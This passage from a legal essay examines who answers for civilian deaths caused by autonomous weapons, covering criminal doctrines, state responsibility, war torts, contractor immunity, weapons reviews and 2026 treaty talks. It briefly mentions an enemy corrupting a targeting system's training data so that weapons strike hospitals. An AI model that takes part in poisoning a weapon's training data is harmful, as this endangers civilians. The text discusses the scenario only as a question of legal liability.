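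Indirect perpetration avoids this weakness because it does not require the colonel to be guilty. If the programmer had written the software to attack weddings and hidden this from the testers, he would have used an unsuspecting colonel to commit murder. Winter thinks this form of liability should remain available but will rarely matter, since programmers have little reason to want their weapons to break the law. An enemy has more reason, and in another of Coco's scenarios a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the other side's training data so that its weapons hit hospitals. Coco would treat the specialist as a direct perpetrator if corrupting the data counts as an attack.

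Winter prefers the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise. In its extended form, people who share a criminal plan also answer for foreseeable crimes that go beyond it. Winter thinks this could cover developers in some contexts, but it does not apply to this case, because the programmer and the colonel shared only a plan to field a lawful weapon. Coco adds that the Rome Statute does not include the doctrine and that the doctrine still requires someone to have committed the further crime. Scharf and Bazzy also reject the doctrine and note that the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia refused to apply the extended form.

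Scharf and Bazzy base their own proposal on the outcome of the Katanga case. The ICC convicted Katanga as an accessory because he had knowingly contributed to the crimes of the fighters who attacked Bogoro, including by supplying weapons. They consider this approach flexible enough to extend to anyone who knowingly contributes to a dangerous targeting system. The system would be a "digital co-perpetrator", and the colonel and the programmer would be its accessories.

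The comparison leaves out the most important fact about Bogoro, that the fighters intended to commit crimes. The court convicted Katanga under a provision on helping a "group of persons acting with a common purpose", and someone who does not share the group's aim must at least know that it intends to commit the crime. A weapon is not a group of persons and has no criminal intention to know about. Katanga's conviction shows that the law can punish someone who stands well behind the killers, but not that it can do so without killers who meant to kill.

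The proposal would work better if the programmer had supplied his software to a militia that he knew was using it to hunt civilians. Coco gives a similar example, a technology company that maintains a system for a client it knows is planning crimes. Existing law may already cover that case without a digital co-perpetrator.

### Deaths that already go unpunished

No court has tested these theories in a case involving an autonomous weapon. Bo found in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another targeting system that uses artificial intelligence. Scharf and Bazzy draw on reports about Israeli targeting software in Gaza, but the 2026 proposals still rely for precedent on older trials of people who used other people to kill.

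A civilian case in Bo's chapter suggests whom prosecutors might charge. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US transport safety board found failings by both the company and the safety driver, who was allegedly watching television on a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the investigation of Uber. In the wedding case, prosecutors might likewise find it easier to pursue the colonel than the people who wrote the software.

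Heller thinks much of this debate holds machines to a standard that soldiers do not meet. A soldier commits no war crime if he fires at a vehicle he honestly believes is an enemy tank and it turns out to be full of civilians, or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller concludes that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists with soldiers. He also expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets, which would make the gap smaller.

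Whether the gap grows depends on how one measures it. In the invented figures used earlier, soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 10 of every 1,000 attacks and a weapon does so in 4. Suppose one of the soldiers' 10 wrongful attacks is deliberate and the other 9 are honest mistakes, while all 4 of the weapon's are accidents. On the strict reading, the law can punish nobody for those 9 mistakes or 4 accidents. Replacing the soldiers with the weapon would therefore reduce the number of unpunishable attacks from 9 to 4, but raise their share of all wrongful attacks from 90 to 100 per cent.

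The number seems more important for someone choosing between the soldiers and the weapon, because each of those attacks leaves families without justice. The share matters for deterrence, because if no likely mistake by a weapon can be a crime, criminal law gives colonels no reason to take a test report seriously.

Bo agrees that the gap already exists and that courts have tried few cases about the conduct of hostilities, but she denies that the gap is inevitable. She attributes it partly to a law written mainly for intended harm, partly to a lack of political will, and partly to the belief that some mistakes are bound to happen. She suspects that what people call a "mistake" is often a failure in the way an army chooses its targets. In her view, the arrival of these weapons is a reason to reconsider the law's present limits.

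Her reply does not refute Heller, because he asks whether the gap is a reason to reject autonomous weapons and she asks whether states should leave it open. One can agree with Heller that soldiers' honest mistakes already go unpunished and still support Ohlin's offence of recklessness, which would apply to an officer who took an unjustified risk with either soldiers or machines.

Heller's own view is that designers and commanders, unlike soldiers in battle, have time to think. This gives some support to such an offence, because it is fairer to expect more of people who have that time. A frightened gunner who mistakes the wedding cars for a military convoy may have only seconds to decide, but the colonel had a written warning and a month to recall the weapon.

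## What states and manufacturers owe when no individual is guilty

Suppose a court acquits the colonel who sent the weapon to patrol the road and the programmer who left the fault in its software. The families of the 30 wedding guests may still have a claim against the colonel's country, and perhaps another against the company that employed the programmer. These claims don't require a criminal conviction, but they are very hard to win.

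### When a state answers for its weapons

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when someone's conduct counts as the state's own and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out this test in articles it completed in 2001. No one needs to have intended to break the law, unless the particular obligation requires it.

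For an army, the first part is easy to satisfy. Article 4 treats the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, as the conduct of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a military command fields an autonomous system, who or what carried out the action therefore does not matter. The state could not escape responsibility by arguing that the software did something nobody ordered, since a state also answers for soldiers who disobey.

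Attributing an attack to a state is much harder if the state gave the weapon to a militia. Article 8 covers private groups only when they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. As Malik and colleagues note, it held that even financing and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and planning their operations was not enough to attribute their acts to the United States.

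The wedding attack probably satisfies the second part of the test too, because attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and the colonel ignored a written warning. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out that international law has not made it a crime to fail to take precautions. The state can therefore owe reparation for this failure even though the colonel goes unpunished.

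State responsibility also suits the drilling crew's case. No one person knew about both the labels and the pipes, but the army and its contractors together knew about both. A court could find that the army as a whole failed to take a feasible precaution. Bo and colleagues warn that it may still be hard to establish when and where the breach occurred, and how one official's failure connects with another's.

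The state's obligation is less certain if the army did everything well. Suppose the tests were thorough, the error rate was low and nobody had reason to expect a wedding on that road. If the rule of distinction forbids only attacks that a careful attacker would have avoided, the state has broken no rule and owes nothing. If the rule forbids the harm itself, the state owes reparation however careful it was. Bo and colleagues treat this as an open problem because lawyers disagree about when unintended harm is a breach.

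### Why victims rarely collect

A state that has committed a wrongful act must make reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or apologising. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a party to a war to pay compensation for its breaches where the case demands it. But the claim usually belongs to the victims' government, not to the victims. If that government sent the weapon itself, or is an ally of the state that did, it may never bring a claim.

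The families could sue in their own courts, but foreign states are generally immune there for what their armed forces do in war. In 2012 the ICJ upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for war crimes German forces committed in the Second World War. The ICJ itself can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 shows that a determined government can obtain compensation for its citizens' deaths. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two countries settled in 1996, before the court had ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million, about $250,000 for each of the 248 Iranians who died, without admitting legal liability. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, where no government brought a case, American officials gave $6,000 in condolence money for each person killed. No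 court decided whether the United States had broken the law in either incident.

### War torts

The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed a form of liability designed for deaths that are nobody's crime. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the wrongdoer has to compensate the victim. The argument of Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons will inevitably commit some serious violations of international humanitarian law without any human acting intentionally or recklessly.
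2. In those cases nobody can be criminally liable, and nobody should be.
3. Domestic law does not rely on criminal punishment alone. It also has torts, which compensate victims and discourage carelessness.
4. International law should likewise recognise "war torts", serious violations for which a state must pay even if no individual is guilty.
5. For autonomous weapons, this liability should be strict. The claimant would have to prove the violation but not that the state had been careless, much as someone who uses explosives may have to pay for damage despite taking every precaution.
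6. The state should pay because it decides which weapons to buy and how to use them, and is in a good position to demand safer ones from manufacturers.

The last step gives the proposal much of its appeal. Suppose a state had to pay $5 million for every civilian convoy its weapon attacked. If the weapon had a 3 per cent chance of attacking each of 100 convoys, the state could expect to pay $15 million for three attacks. The programmer's one-week repair would be very cheap by comparison, and the army would have a financial reason to ask the company whether it knew of such faults.

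Strict liability would also settle whether a state owes compensation when its army took care, but only if states defined the violation by its result. If a reasonable mistake is not a violation, the victims' families still have no claim. A treaty on war torts would have to state that an autonomous weapon's attack on civilians counts as a violation, whatever precautions its users took.

If states had to pay for the mistakes of autonomous weapons but not those of soldiers, wars could become more dangerous for civilians, because a state could save money by sending soldiers even where they would kill more civilians. The obvious remedy is to compensate victims of both, and Crootof's later work extends the idea to civilian harm in war more generally. That would be fairer to victims, who lose as much either way, but it would cost states much more and make them less likely to agree.

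Another objection is that war torts would put a price on civilian lives, letting a rich state treat unlawful deaths as a running cost. This is a real danger if payments are small or if the state stops investigating once it has paid. The objection is weaker against Crootof's proposal, which keeps criminal liability for people who act intentionally or recklessly. Campaigners for a ban may also fear that compensation would make the weapons look acceptable. But states already use such weapons, and refusing to compensate today's victims seems unlikely to bring a ban closer.

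The practical obstacle, as with ordinary state responsibility, is that a state has to accept a court or claims commission that can order it to pay. The states most likely to use autonomous weapons have the least to gain from accepting one.

### Suing the company

The families might have a better chance suing a company, which has no state immunity of its own. If a car's brakes fail because of a bad design, the victim can usually sue the manufacturer without proving that anyone committed a crime. Two American cases have made such lawsuits much harder when the product is a weapon.

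In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, sued the helicopter's manufacturer. Boyle had survived a crash into the sea but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, since it opened outwards and the pressure of the water held it shut. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if:

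1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the government should decide the trade-offs in military design, including those between safety and fighting power. If juries could penalise contractors for those decisions, the contractors would raise their prices, and the government would end up paying for decisions over which nobody could sue it directly.

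This defence is easier to apply to a helicopter hatch than to a trained network. An army might specify how reliably a weapon must recognise convoys but let the company choose the training data, labels and objective. The company would struggle to show that the government had approved the design feature that caused the deaths, because no official had considered the rule that the network learned. The company would have a stronger case if officials had also approved the training data and the tests.

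The duty to warn gives companies a reason to pass on what their engineers know. In the wedding case, the company could lose the defence if the programmer's record of the fault never reached the army. But it could reply that the government already knew, because the army's testers had found the fault themselves.

*Koohi v. United States* (1992) is a larger obstacle. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis defence system. American law allows some negligence claims against the government, but not those arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. A federal appeals court held that this exclusion covered the downing of the airliner, although Congress had not declared war and the crew had hit the wrong target. It also dismissed the claims against the companies, reasoning that in combat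 nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against.

A court that followed *Koohi* would probably dismiss the wedding families' claim without examining the software. It might do so even if the company had met none of the conditions in *Boyle*, because the protection depends on how the army used the weapon, not on how the government approved it. There is a good reason to stop judges second-guessing a captain in the middle of a battle, but it is much less clear why that should protect an engineer who left a known fault in place two years earlier.

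### Human Rights Watch's argument

Human Rights Watch has long argued that civil law cannot make up for the weakness of criminal law. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it said that governments and their contractors have immunity, and that victims, often in poor countries far from the court, would have to prove a defect in a very complicated machine. It added that a scheme that paid victims without proof of fault would help with their losses but would not establish that anyone had done wrong.

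The two organisations kept to this view in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which treats the problem as one of human rights. People whose rights a state violates are entitled to a remedy, including a proper investigation. The report argues that autonomous weapons would undermine this right because operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would be hard to hold to account. It also considers police use of these weapons. Wartime exclusions like the one in *Koohi* would not normally apply there, but a defect would still be hard to prove.

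The argument is right about how little victims can expect under present law, but it is less convincing as an objection to autonomy in particular. The families in *Koohi* lost even though the Vincennes had a human crew and its captain gave the order to fire, so human control does not by itself give victims a remedy. Legislatures created or accepted most of these immunities and could narrow them. The difficulty of proof is more specific to autonomous weapons, since a family cannot show that a network learned the wrong thing without its training data and test results.

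### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state to review the legality of a new weapon while studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it. This review offers a chance to examine those records before anyone dies. A lawyer reviewing a rifle mainly has to consider what its bullets do to people, but one reviewing an autonomous weapon also has to consider whether its choice of targets can comply with the law, and therefore what its designers did.

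A reviewer of the drone that killed the drilling crew could have asked to see the labelling instructions and found that they were written for a convoy-warning system. The reviewer could also have asked why the designers chose their decision threshold, what ratio of harm to military value it implied, and which landscapes the tests had left out. If the designers had to sign their answers, investigators would later have a record of what each designer knew. Article 36 does not require any of this, but nothing prevents a state from doing it.

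The reviews have serious limits as a form of accountability. States need not publish the results, and Malik and colleagues report that no state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol, although the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews.

Software updates also weaken weapons reviews, because a review of last year's network may be of little use for this year's. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) that meets in Geneva, said that states should, "in addition to their legal obligations", review any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the quoted words because weapons reviews are already a legal obligation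 for many states.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander who decides where and when to send an autonomous weapon, knowing how it behaves, might satisfy the requirement for human judgment.

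The directive requires realistic testing, operator training and a legal review. The weapon must be able to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. If the software changes, including through machine learning, testers must check it again. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before they enter service. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

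These rules are sensible, and requiring two approvals for a weapon makes people responsible for justifying it. But the directive is an internal policy, so a family could not ask a court to enforce it, and a defence secretary could rewrite it without consulting Congress.

### Telling the legislature

Malik and colleagues want an outside body to learn about such decisions while they still matter. Their proposal covers cyber weapons that can act without a person approving each operation, when they are used offensively and might damage civilian infrastructure. The government would have to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising such a use. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was deploying and commanding the weapon and had assessed proportionality, and it would describe the range of targets and the foreseeable damage to others. To discourage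 empty paperwork, the committee could question the reviewers in a closed session, because a false account is harder to maintain under questioning than in writing.

The study examined committees in six democracies and found that existing law prevents all of them from receiving such a notice, except possibly the US congressional intelligence committees, and those only for some operations. Australia's committee may not review particular operations at all. Britain's may do so only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is no longer under way. Malik and colleagues prefer something closer to Canadian law, under which a minister can delay a review while an operation is in progress but must give reasons and let the review go ahead once the operation ends.

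Governments could adapt the idea to weapons that kill. American law already requires the defence secretary to notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, mainly attempts to kill or capture specific people. The law might not require notice when an autonomous weapon searches for anything matching a target profile, because no specific person is chosen in advance. A notice about such a weapon should include its tolerance level and the places where testers advised against using it. If a committee had learned of the warning about dusty roads, it could have asked the colonel's superiors about it during the month she had the weapon on patrol.

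The notice would not give legislators a veto, and it could easily arrive after the first attack. The study notes that a government might avoid the duty by never formally completing its internal assessment, so it proposes that the decision to deploy the weapon should trigger the notice automatically.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

In 2019 the expert group in Geneva adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". No government has seriously disputed this. The principle rules out blaming the weapon but does not specify which human should answer, or for what.

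The December 2025 draft repeated the principle. It would require states to ensure that individuals are accountable, operate the weapons within a responsible chain of command, and have effective internal ways of investigating incidents. States should also provide understandable controls and proper training. The draft did not require states to compensate victims or to let anyone outside the government investigate.

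The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records general relief that the group had reached any agreement. The report kept measures on responsibility and accountability, but Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes. France listed how to put accountability into practice and the legal review of modified weapons among the subjects still missing.

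The most important loss for victims is probably traceability, the ability to work out afterwards why the weapon did what it did. An earlier draft had asked states to make the weapons' effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. Human Rights Watch asked in January for this passage to be included, and Brazil, Mexico and Cuba were still objecting to its omission in September. Türkiye said on 4 September that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. Investigators would need those records, among others, to find out whether a designer was at fault.

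### For and against binding rules

The table summarises what some of the governments told the preparatory meeting in September.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Start negotiating new rules. Brazil, New Zealand and Panama specified a binding instrument or a new protocol |
| Switzerland | Aim for a binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments |
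| France | Negotiations are possible, but the mandate must have everyone's agreement |
| China | Keep developing rules, under a mandate that all can accept |
| India | Continue structured discussions, without stigmatising the technology |
| Singapore | A binding treaty would be premature if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out |
| United States | Do more expert work on how existing law applies, and exchange national practice |
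| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own forms of human control |

Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, which is close to Arkin's view. But even if they could, that would not show that existing law is enough, because states could write Heller's standard into a treaty and require proof that a weapon does at least as well as soldiers.

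Singapore's objection is harder to answer, because a treaty without Russia or the United States would not bind the armies that matter most. It might still influence them. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which governments negotiated outside the consensus talks in Geneva, made the weapon much less acceptable even though the largest military powers never joined. But several European states near Russia have recently left the ban because they want mines for their own defence, which gives some support to Singapore's objection.

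The ICRC (2026) asked for rules that are stricter as well as legally binding. In a working paper for the August session, it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would make responsibility easier to assign, because a commander who used an autonomous weapon against people, or against pickup trucks that might be armed, would break the rule regardless of the weapon's error rate.

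In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador chairing the CCW committee then proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

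Some governments opposed even that when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in November. The convention decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia as the main opponents of a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

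On 21 November the conference told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. States that oppose binding rules can therefore take part in the drafting for two years and still refuse to be bound by the result. Switzerland, which presided, called the decision a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

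### What developers and the Pentagon said in 2026

Companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence can also set limits through their contracts. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop two restrictions, one of them on fully autonomous weapons. He objected that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for such weapons, so supplying them for this purpose would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not argue that machines must never decide to kill, and he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become critical to national defence.

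Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using artificial intelligence to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. But it did not want a supplier to dictate how it could use what it had bought. After Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic challenged this in court.

A government answerable to voters has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But a manufacturer that knows its product is unfit for a certain use has good reason to refuse to supply it for that use, and would be more to blame if it kept quiet. If the company that built the convoy weapon had refused to let the army use it on civilian roads in dusty weather, the wedding guests might have lived.

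OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and said its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published was narrower, barring the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each target.
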